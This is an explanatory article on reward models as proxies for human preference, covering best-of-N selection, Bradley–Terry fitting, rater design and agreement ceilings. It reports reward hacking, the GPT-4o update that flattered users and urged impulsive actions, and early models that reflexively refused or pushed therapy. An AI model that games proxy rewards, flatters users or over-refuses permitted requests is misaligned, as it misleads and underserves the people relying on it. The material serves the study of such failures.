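# Reward models as proxies for human preference: what a single score measures, and what it limits when choosing among sampled responses

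## What a reward model is and how best-of-N uses it

A reward model is a trained model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to predict human preference. The prompt is the text a language model receives, usually a user's question preceded by the developer's background instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation, and the response is the text it produces. Because a language model generates text by randomly sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the same prompt can produce different responses, some better than others. People can compare a few responses by hand but can't read every one that a widely used system writes, so developers train a reward model on a sample of human judgments and use its scores in place of human judgments for the rest.

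Most reward models return a single number, called a scalar score, so any two responses to a prompt can be ranked. Such a model is a language model with a small extra layer on top that turns the network's internal summary of the prompt and response into the score (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### Why developers learn preference from comparisons

For some tasks, a program can test whether a response succeeds, by checking a sum against the known answer or running code against test cases. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert gives an example with no such test, in which two chatbots responded differently to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Nobody can write down a rule for which poem is better, though a reader may well prefer one.

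Rules written by hand also tend to miss their target. A developer who rewards medical answers for recommending a doctor will give full marks to an answer that recommends a doctor and does nothing else. It is easier to have a rater compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives the example of two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. One is that molecules in the air scatter short wavelengths, and the other is "the atmosphere and stuff". A rater can choose between them in seconds without being able to write the better one.

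Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the approach's advantages include letting people convey a goal without specifying a reward function by hand, and that a judgment can be easier to supply than a demonstration. They trace the idea to revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose.

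To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A score of 1.9 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt, such as 1.6.

### Training with the score, and selecting with it

The score is better known as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments of a language model's responses, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The reward model replaces the environment used in older reinforcement learning, such as a game with a fixed rule for awarding points. In RLHF, developers have to learn the rule from people, and training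 passes any mistake in it on to the language model.

Best-of-N leaves the language model as it is and uses the score to choose among finished responses:

1. Draw N responses to one prompt from the base model. In best-of-N this means whichever language model supplies the samples, even one that has already gone through RLHF. (In writing on RLHF the same term often means the model before that training.)
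2. Run the reward model on the prompt together with each response, and record the N scores.
3. Return the response with the highest score and discard the others.

In one row of a table by Lambert, four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so best-of-N shows the user the first. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which devote extra computation to each query, often use related techniques. Rejection sampling follows the same steps, but the developers then train the language model on the selected responses.

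Best-of-N can return a good response only if the base model has produced one. Coverage is the chance that at least one of the sampled responses is good, whether or not the reward model picks it. Suppose a fifth of a model's responses to some prompt are good and the draws are independent. Four samples then give a coverage of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and sixteen give 97%. A perfect reward model would pick a good response whenever there was one, so its success rate would equal the coverage. One that scored at random would pick a good response 20% of the time, however many samples were drawn. Most real reward models fall between these two, though a bad enough one can do worse than random. The reward model can therefore limit how much extra samples help.

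A developer with many prompts and a fixed number of samples also needs a sample allocation, a rule for dividing the samples among the prompts. A good allocation can raise coverage on prompts where it is low, but the developer still uses the same reward model to choose among the responses to each prompt.

### Three kinds of reward model and one medical question

Which response wins depends on what the developers trained the model to score. Take a user who writes: "I take warfarin, a blood thinner, and my back hurts. How much ibuprofen can I take?" The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, so a careful pharmacist would say none, unless the prescriber agrees. The base model produces four answers:

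- Answer A gives a full dosing schedule, up to the daily maximum, and ignores the warfarin.
- Answer B advises against ibuprofen, explains the bleeding risk, and suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen) after a word with the pharmacist about the dose.
- Answer C declines to give medical advice and refers the user to a doctor.
- Answer D is warm and well laid out, mentions bleeding, and then wrongly tells the user that a couple of tablets a day are fine with food.

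A single-property reward model scores one named quality, such as helpfulness, which the developers might define for their raters as how fully an answer provides what the user asked for.

An overall-preference reward model learns from raters' answers to the question "which response is better?" and combines many qualities into one score. Lambert's list of influences on that score includes honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's culture and the interface the rater used.

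A multi-property preference model returns a separate score for each of several qualities, here helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Somebody then has to combine those scores to choose a response, and the simplest way is to average them.

The scores below are invented, but nothing about them is far-fetched.

| Answer | Helpfulness model | Overall-preference model | Multi-property model (helpfulness / accuracy / safety) | Average of the three |
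|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full dosing schedule | 9 | −1.1 | 9 / 3 / 1 | 4.3 |
| B: advises against, explains | 6 | 1.6 | 6 / 9 / 9 | 8.0 |
| C: declines to advise | 1 | −0.8 | 1 / 8 / 10 | 6.3 |
| D: warm, with an error | 8 | 1.9 | 8 / 6 / 4 | 6.0 |

Best-of-4 with the helpfulness model returns A, the most dangerous of the four answers. A's high score is correct, since A does supply what the user asked for. The helpfulness score is easy to interpret but unsuitable as the only basis for choosing an answer. The overall-preference model selects D, because raters without medical training liked answers with that tone and layout and missed errors like D's. This score is at least meant to measure which answer is better overall, but nobody can tell from the 1.9 which features of D produced it.

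The multi-property model returns B, but that result depends as much on the equal weights as on the model. If the developer gives helpfulness 80% of the weight and the other two qualities 10% each, A wins, 7.6 to 6.6.

### Why a proxy's errors matter more in selection

The true reward is the quality people care about. For the warfarin question, it is roughly what the user would want if they fully understood the consequences. Developers cannot measure that directly from a response, so they use a measurable stand-in, or proxy, such as the reward model's score. To study the gap between the proxy and the true reward, researchers often substitute something they can compute for the true reward, such as an answer key or a stronger "gold" reward model.

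Part of the gap comes from the training data. Casper and colleagues point out that developers fit reward models to human approval rather than to a ground-truth rating of what is desirable, so a response can score higher by looking good. The fitting also adds errors. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* that reward models often give too much weight to length, phrasing and style.

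Pairwise accuracy is a common measure of how closely a reward model tracks its target. It is the share of response pairs that the model orders the same way as the human or reference label. Suppose a pharmacist ranks four answers B, C, D, A from best to worst, and the overall-preference model ranks them D, B, C, A. The model orders four of the six pairs correctly. Its ranking is a tolerable description of the batch, since it puts the worst answer last and B above the refusal, but the model fails as a selector because both of its mistakes involve D, the answer it returns. With only A, B and C in the batch, it would have ordered every pair correctly and returned B. Adding D raised the winning score from 1.6 to 1.9 but made the returned answer worse.

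Best-of-N tends to pick responses whose scores are too high. Suppose each score equals the response's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. The errors cancel across all responses, so the average score is right, but the top scorer usually gets there partly through a large error in its favor. On average, only half of its lead in score reflects higher quality. With 4 samples, the winner's true quality is about 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.0 for a perfect selector. With 100 samples, the figures are 1.8 and 2.5. More samples still help in this case, but choosing by reward model score loses the same 29% of the possible gain.

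Independent errors do less harm than errors that follow a pattern. If the reward model overrates confident, well-formatted text, for example, a larger batch is more likely to contain a response whose score is inflated by that error. Over-optimization, also called reward hacking, means selecting so hard on the proxy score that the true reward falls while the score keeps rising.

Pairwise accuracy does not show where in the ranking the mistakes fall, and Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy". A more direct check is the win rate of the selected responses, which is how often a judge prefers them to comparison responses, with ties counted as half. But win rate is also a flawed proxy if the judge shares the reward model's blind spots.

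### Scalar reward models in current practice

The conventional scalar reward model, fitted to human comparisons, now has alternatives. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) criticize scalar rewards for being uninterpretable and for failing to capture the many aspects of a response's quality. The alternatives are rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria, and generative judges (or generative reward models), which are language models that evaluate a response in text, often reasoning before they give a verdict. Many systems combine rubrics with generative judges.

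DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, stopped using conventional scalar reward models when post-training its V4 model series (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Simple rules and test cases can check answers to tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, the team built rubric-guided training data and used the language model itself to judge answers as well as write them, training both abilities together. They found that a small, diverse set of human annotations was then enough.

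*GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based rewards, outcome reward models (trained models that score a finished response) and generative judges. The outcome models give steady signals and make training efficient, but a language model in training can more easily exploit superficial patterns in their scores. The generative judges are harder to exploit this way, but their scores vary more.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that reasons about each response alongside a fixed reference response and outputs its confidence that the response wins. The developers convert this confidence into a Bradley–Terry win rate, so training still uses a single number. Rubrics usually produce a single number too. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that a judge assesses each criterion and the system combines the results into a scalar reward. Three technical reports, all from Chinese laboratories,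 are a small sample, but in two of them the biggest change is in how the number is produced.

Which method best predicts human preference is less settled. Lambert writes that generative judges tend to trail trained reward models on tests of reward models, and cites judges from 2024 and 2025. But in *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a generative judge that outperformed strong open scalar reward models on four such tests. The judge is a language model without special training that writes criteria for each pair of responses and compares the pair on every criterion. The newer result is probably a better indication of how the methods compare in 2026.

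But a rubric score is still a proxy. In an experiment from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a judge model preferred a rubric-trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs. The preferred answers from the rubric-trained model passed a redundancy check 0–1% of the time, compared with 35–42% for the preferred answers from the untrained model. The training had made the answers more complete but less focused, and a second judge model did not rate the added completeness as worth the length.

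All of these laboratories describe rewards for training. Lambert notes that a generative judge can replace the reward model in best-of-N, but the amount of computation differs. A scalar model scores each response in one pass, while a judge that reasons in text has to write an evaluation for each of the N responses. A judge that works on pairs also needs something to compare each response with.

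## Deciding what the raters are asked to judge

A reward model learns to predict how a particular group of people answered a particular question. If developers ask raters which response is more helpful, a high score reflects what those raters understood by "helpful", and more training on the same answers won't turn it into a measure of accuracy. Developers therefore determine much of what the score can represent before training, when they write the question, choose the form of the answer and pick the raters.

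### One named property or overall quality

When raters judge only one property, their labels leave out everything else, such as the danger of the full dosing schedule in the warfarin example, but developers can check those labels against a definition. Labels for overall quality also reflect qualities that nobody thought to list, but each rater decides privately how much each quality counts.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI had hired raters make one overall choice between two summaries. Their instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post and ending with style. OpenAI told the raters that there were no hard rules for trading one quality off against another, and expected them to learn how through practice and feedback.

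Raters may also be given different criteria for the reward model's training data than for the final evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, labelers prioritized helpfulness in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned priorities that its developers did not fully share. Asking whether a response was "potentially harmful" also required labelers to speculate about how somebody might use it, so the team switched to more concrete questions, such as whether the response denigrated a protected class.

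### Comparisons, rankings and ratings

Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduced to a chosen and a rejected response, and keeps ratings of single responses as supplementary data. One rater's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, even if both would choose the same response from a pair. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) cites earlier research in which comparisons varied less between annotators than ratings did, though comparisons are still highly subjective. One advantage of ratings is that a rater can give low marks to both responses when both are bad. A comparison between the two dangerous answers about ibuprofen would still label one of them as the chosen response.

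Ranking several responses gives more comparisons than judging separate pairs, for the same amount of reading. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, but developers disagree about what to do with weak preferences. Anthropic dropped the weakest level from its 2022 data and treated the rest as equal. In OpenAI's summarization project, low-confidence labels were less useful for training, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response only 68.0% of the time. Because "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent, the researchers tested models only on pairs where the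 rater had called one response "much better", which made the test cleaner but left out close calls.

### Who gives the judgments

Experts can catch errors like the one in answer D, the friendly answer that allowed a couple of tablets a day, but they are scarce and expensive, and they disagree with one another. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

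Crowd workers are easy to find in large numbers, but they usually have neither the time nor the knowledge to check facts. They also have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Users know what they wanted, and collecting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings costs the developer almost nothing. But a user who asks about warfarin because they don't know the answer is unlikely to notice a wrong one, and may give a thumbs-up to whatever is pleasant to read.

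AI judges are cheap and consistent. On 300 prompts in *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time. Humans and language models agreed about as often or more, reaching 90.33% in one case, and language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. But consistency alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because models with similar training can make the same mistakes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI judges on pairs of responses in which one flattered the user and agreed with them excessively. The judges chose that response about 75–85% of the time, while human raters chose it about half the time.

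### Helpfulness against harmlessness in Anthropic's 2022 data

The best-known attempt to collect judgments of two properties separately is Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Crowd workers talked with a language model and chose between two possible responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behavior, which is known as red teaming, and chose the *more harmful* response, so the one they rejected counted as better. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

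The researchers largely let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. They selected which workers to keep based on the quality of the workers' conversations and did not filter on agreement. The instructions said that lying isn't helpful and that workers should be suspicious of web links, which the model often invented. Workers still often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

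Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons scored far below chance, which is about 50%, on the harmlessness comparisons, and the reverse was also true. This happened because a more helpful answer can also be more harmful, as when someone asks for help with a bank robbery. Training on a mixture of the two kinds of comparisons largely solved the problem for large models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for their smallest model and 1.5% for their largest.

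Asking raters to choose the worse response caused a second problem. The data showed in detail what a model should avoid but contained few good replies to harmful requests, and a flat refusal was enough to score well. Earlier in the project, language models trained against these scores recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues had hoped for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They advised other developers to have raters choose the better response in most cases.

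Within the year, in *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but switched to having a language model judge harmlessness against a short list of written principles. The older dataset remained in wide use, and later researchers found many doubtful labels in it. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on it and averaged their scores. For about 25% of the pairs, the average favored the response that the worker had rejected, even though the models had been trained on those labels. The researchers then had GPT-4 label the validation data. It agreed with the original label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models supported that label most strongly, and for 16.4% of the 500 where they supported it least.

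Reversing the most doubtful labels improved the reward models' accuracy on validation data. Some of those labels were surely mistakes. But GPT-4 had cleaned the validation data, so part of the improvement may come from matching GPT-4's preferences more closely and the workers' less.

### What an agreement rate implies about accuracy

Papers on reward models often cite agreement rates of roughly 63–73% as evidence that preference data is noisy. The figures come from three projects and measure different things. Raters who chose between two responses at random would agree 50% of the time.

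| Data | Raters compared | Agreement | Highest possible accuracy against one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues (2022) | Researchers with crowd workers | about 63% | cannot be calculated from this figure |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Labelers who made the training data | 72.6% | 73–84% |
| InstructGPT (2022) | Separate labelers, used only for evaluation | 77.3% | 77–87% |
| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Labelers with each other | 72% | 72–83% |
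| OpenAI summaries (2020) | Researchers with each other | 73% | 73–84% |

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites the lowest figure, 63%, as the agreement between annotators. Bai and colleagues measured agreement between crowd workers and Anthropic's own researchers, on about 320 examples that Bai and colleagues suspected were a poor sample. The figure therefore doesn't show how often two crowd workers agreed with each other. High agreement doesn't prove careful work either. The InstructGPT labelers who had not taken the screening test agreed with each other more often than those who had.

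A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which raters agree with each other, because the agreement rate includes the noise of two raters, while accuracy against a human label includes the noise of only one. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* wrongly treats its experts' 71.4% agreement rate as a "practical upper bound" on accuracy, and it attributes most of its model's remaining errors to ambiguous examples.

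Suppose a share p of all possible raters would choose the more popular response in a pair. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always picks the more popular response matches a random rater with probability p. If p is 84% for every pair, the raters agree 73% of the time, but a model can be 84% accurate. If raters are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they also agree 73% of the time, but no model can be more than 73% accurate. In general, when the agreement rate is a, the ceiling on accuracy lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, which gives the ranges in the table. For the experts' 71.4%, the range is 71–83%, so their model, at 65.68%, may have had far more room to improve than the paper suggests. If each test label is the majority vote of several raters, the ceiling can be even higher.

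The summarization project gives some idea of where in the range the ceiling lies. Taking the majority vote of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting would not have helped if every disputed pair had been a toss-up, so the ceiling was probably above 72%. Researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that agreement may have come from one colleague giving in to another, but much of the original disagreement was probably oversight. InstructGPT's reward model was 72.4% accurate at predicting the labelers it had learned from, almost exactly their rate of agreement with each other. By the same calculation, the limit could be as high as 84%, so the model may still have been below it. Its accuracy on labelers it had not learned from was 69.6%.

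A reward model can be better than the ceiling on its measured accuracy suggests. A model that always picked the more popular response would represent its raters' majority view perfectly and still score only 73% or 84% on the test. With enough data, raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out, but when raters disagree because they want different things, no single score can satisfy all of them.

Best-of-N involves harder comparisons than an average over the dataset suggests, because it always compares responses from the same model. In the summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same trained model. Bai and colleagues found that one reward model's accuracy fell from 74% on their earliest data to 70% and then 67% on later batches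 with better responses. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), reward model scores tracked human ratings less closely for responses of similar quality and for responses that raters disagreed about.

### What moves raters besides quality

More data does not remove a bias that raters share, and an accuracy test based on the same kind of rater counts that bias as correct.

Length is the most often mentioned bias, but human raters may not be its main cause. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen responses were on average only about three words longer than rejected ones. Even a large gap would not have shown that raters prefer length itself, since longer answers may contain more information. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement or vagueness) while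 keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, and there were 100 pairs per feature.

On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, with a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choice, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. Reward models and people agreed most about lists. The reward models' training labels mildly favored some of these features. When only one of two responses used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. A reward model can greatly amplify a weak tendency in its raters' choices.

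The evidence on confident tone is less direct. When Bai and colleagues tested their reward model on a question about how US presidential elections work, it scored a fluent answer with the wrong number of electors well above an admission of not knowing. It may have learned this from the crowd workers' ratings, since they also liked invented links. But researchers wrote the wrong answer by hand, and the reward model was trained only on responses from language models, so the unfamiliar text may also have affected the score.

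Researchers have studied agreement with the user much more. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality on average and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, against the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

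In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and randomly assigned about 400 people to the resulting versions, half to discuss policy and half to get feedback on emails. On a standard test, the version told to put accuracy before agreement kept to the right answer under pressure from a user 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the one told to flatter heavily. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on another test.

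*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that, for personal and workplace conflicts, ratings rose from critical responses to neutral or mildly affirming ones, then fell as the flattery grew heavier. A reward model trained on ratings like these would probably favor mild agreement over both necessary criticism and heavy flattery.

The choice of raters may also matter. In most of these experiments, people rated an assistant that had agreed with them. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters judged responses to someone else's opinions, and they showed no clear preference for flattery. The experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about users' feedback on their own conversations.

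### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned this with GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. It began releasing an update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday night, the company had changed the model's background instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

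OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on May 2. The GPT‑4o update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The clicks probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favor agreeable responses.

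OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change that data caused. It is also unclear whether using this data was new. The second post describes an additional signal introduced with this update, while the first presents such feedback as an ordinary part of training. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought this was the first use of thumbs data as an additional reward, and that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

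OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the model, while some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model based on the user results, and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had warned about this problem six years earlier. If the same raters supply the training data and evaluate the result, a good evaluation shows that the model learned to please them, but not that their judgments capture what the developers care about. OpenAI has since said it would test for sycophancy before releases,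 give more weight to expert testers, and block a launch over behavior problems even when user trials look good.

### A later case, traced to one reward

OpenAI traced the cause more precisely in a less serious case. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to often use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions.

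OpenAI then compared responses to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". The reward was meant to encourage one property, the Nerdy personality's playful and nerdy style, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it also tended to score the responses with creature words higher. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because it shows that the reward favored the behavior. OpenAI did not explain how it built the reward, so human raters may have had nothing to do with the error.

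Although OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy instructions, the habit of mentioning goblins grew at nearly the same relative rate without them. The company thinks that its models' own responses, including some that mentioned goblins, then ended up in later training data. Best-of-N would have left the base model unchanged, but the same reward would have favored a response with a goblin whenever the batch contained one. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. It had begun training GPT-5.5 by then, so it had to add a rule against mentioning goblins to that model's instructions for coding work.

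## Fitting a single score, and when one score cannot fit

Developers usually turn raters' choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The model assumes that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, but some patterns of human choice contradict this. The contradiction can go unnoticed in training, which produces a score for every response whether or not any set of scores could match the data.

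### From choices to scores

Give each response to a prompt a positive strength h, and suppose the odds that a rater chooses response y over response z equal h(y)/h(z). If y is three times as strong as z, raters choose y 75% of the time. The score r is the natural logarithm of the strength, which turns a ratio of strengths into a difference between scores. If P is the probability that a rater prefers y, then:

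log(P / (1 − P)) = r(y) − r(z)

The left side is the log-odds of the preference. Solving for P gives the Bradley–Terry probability:

P = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training looks for the scores that would have made the raters' actual choices most probable. As Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, set out, this means minimizing the average of the following loss over all comparisons:

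loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one, and large when it scores well below. Each comparison raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, so the labels the model rated least likely move the scores most.

Suppose 100 raters compare two responses and 73 choose the first. If the two scores are equal, the average loss is 0.693. A gap of 2 overstates the preference and gives a loss of 0.667. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.583 at a gap of log(73/27), or 0.995, so a 73% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 1. In the invented scores for the warfarin question, answer D (the friendly one with the error) scored 1.9 and answer B scored 1.6. By the same conversion, the model predicts that 57% of raters would prefer D.

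Gaps also add up. If 73% of raters prefer y to z and 73% prefer z to a third response, the predicted share who prefer y to the third is 88%, because two gaps of 1 make a gap of 2. Raters may not behave that way, so the assumption can be tested.

The gap between two responses' scores measures how consistently raters prefer one to the other, and they can be very consistent about something minor. Correcting a typo might win 99% of comparisons, for a gap of 4.6, while a dangerous dosing error that most raters miss produces a gap near zero. If raters are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single best fit.

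### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Suppose a reward model gives two goldfish poems scores of 5 and 4, and two answers about warfarin scores of 3 and 1. It predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first poem and 88% the first warfarin answer. Adding 10 to both warfarin scores makes them 13 and 11. The gap is still 2, so the prediction and the training loss stay the same, but the better warfarin answer now outscores the better poem by 8 points instead of trailing it by 2. Raters compared only responses to the same prompt, so their choices fit both versions equally well.

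In practice one network scores every prompt, so its scores include some constant for each. That constant depends on the network's starting weights, its design and what it learned from other prompts, and the preference labels don't constrain it directly. Best-of-N is unaffected, because it compares responses to one prompt. But a rule such as "show the user any answer that scores above 4" depends on the constant, as does any plan to give more samples to the prompts with the lowest scores.

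Developers can remove the constant by subtracting the average score of the base model's responses to the same prompt. A score of zero then means the response is as good as the base model's average response, which may still be bad. The gap between two responses' scores doesn't need this correction, and if the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, a gap of 1 means a 73% preference for the higher-scoring response on any prompt. But a 73% preference between two poems may matter much less than one between two medical answers.

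### Testing for cycles

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of log(60/40), or 0.405, and the three sum to about 1.22 around the loop. Score gaps around a loop always sum to zero, because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

So no three scores can match these preferences. If raters compare the pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% preference in every pair. This tie is fairly reasonable for choosing a response, because whichever one the system returns, 60% of raters would have preferred a particular one of the others. However, the tied scores don't distinguish this case from one where raters have no preference at all.

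*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives the general criterion for fitting a single score. Two responses to the same prompt are linked if raters have compared them. When the links connect all the responses and raters are never unanimous, scores that reproduce every preference probability exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop.

Data can fail this test without containing a cycle. If 73% of raters prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 73% prefer A to C, the order is A, B, C. But the log-odds around the loop sum to about 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, not 0, so the Bradley–Terry model cannot reproduce the percentages. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) requires only that the response a majority prefers have the higher score. Such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences are transitive, meaning that if A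 beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C.

Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly, and they propose ordinary binary classifiers as another way to learn that order. The argument is strong for best-of-N, because only the order of the scores affects which response the user sees.

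Running either test takes more data than most developers collect. With 100 votes on each pair in the 60% cycle, the sum of 1.22 is more than three times its standard error of 0.35. With 10 votes on each, the standard error rises to 1.12, and the cycle cannot be distinguished from noise. A dataset with only two responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle. A single rater's ranking of several responses, the format InstructGPT's labelers used, cannot contain one either, because ranking them forces the rater to be consistent.

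Passing the test doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing. Xing points out that a consistent bias toward familiar formats adds to the score of every response in such a format, and the Bradley–Terry model still fits perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues describe another case, in which developers build synthetic pairs by drawing every winner from a "good" model and every loser independently from a "bad" one. The Bradley–Terry model fits this data by construction, but the score measures how much more likely the good model was than the bad one to write the response, whether or not any person preferred it.

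### What the fit converges to when the test fails

Pukdee and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the raters' actual preference probabilities. "Closest" means having the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one set of probabilities predicts another, with more weight given to pairs that raters compared more often. Xing shows that for mild preferences this is approximately a weighted least-squares fit, which chooses the scores whose differences are closest to the log-odds of the raters' preferences. The scores can't capture any cyclic part of the log-odds, such as when raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

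The part of the preferences that a single score loses can change the winner even when there is no majority cycle. In an example by Xing, A is truly the best response, B is second and C is worst, and a majority of raters prefers the better response in each pair. The preferences below come from a version in which raters compare the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks above A.

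| Pair | Raters who prefer the first response | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 88% | 75% |

Best-of-N would return B, although 60% of raters prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C. The fit raises B's score above A's to account for B's lopsided win over C. A scalar score could have represented the right order, so the error comes from the loss, which weakens Sun and Shen's argument. If raters had compared B with C less than half as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would have put A first, so the winner depends partly on which pairs the developers chose to show.

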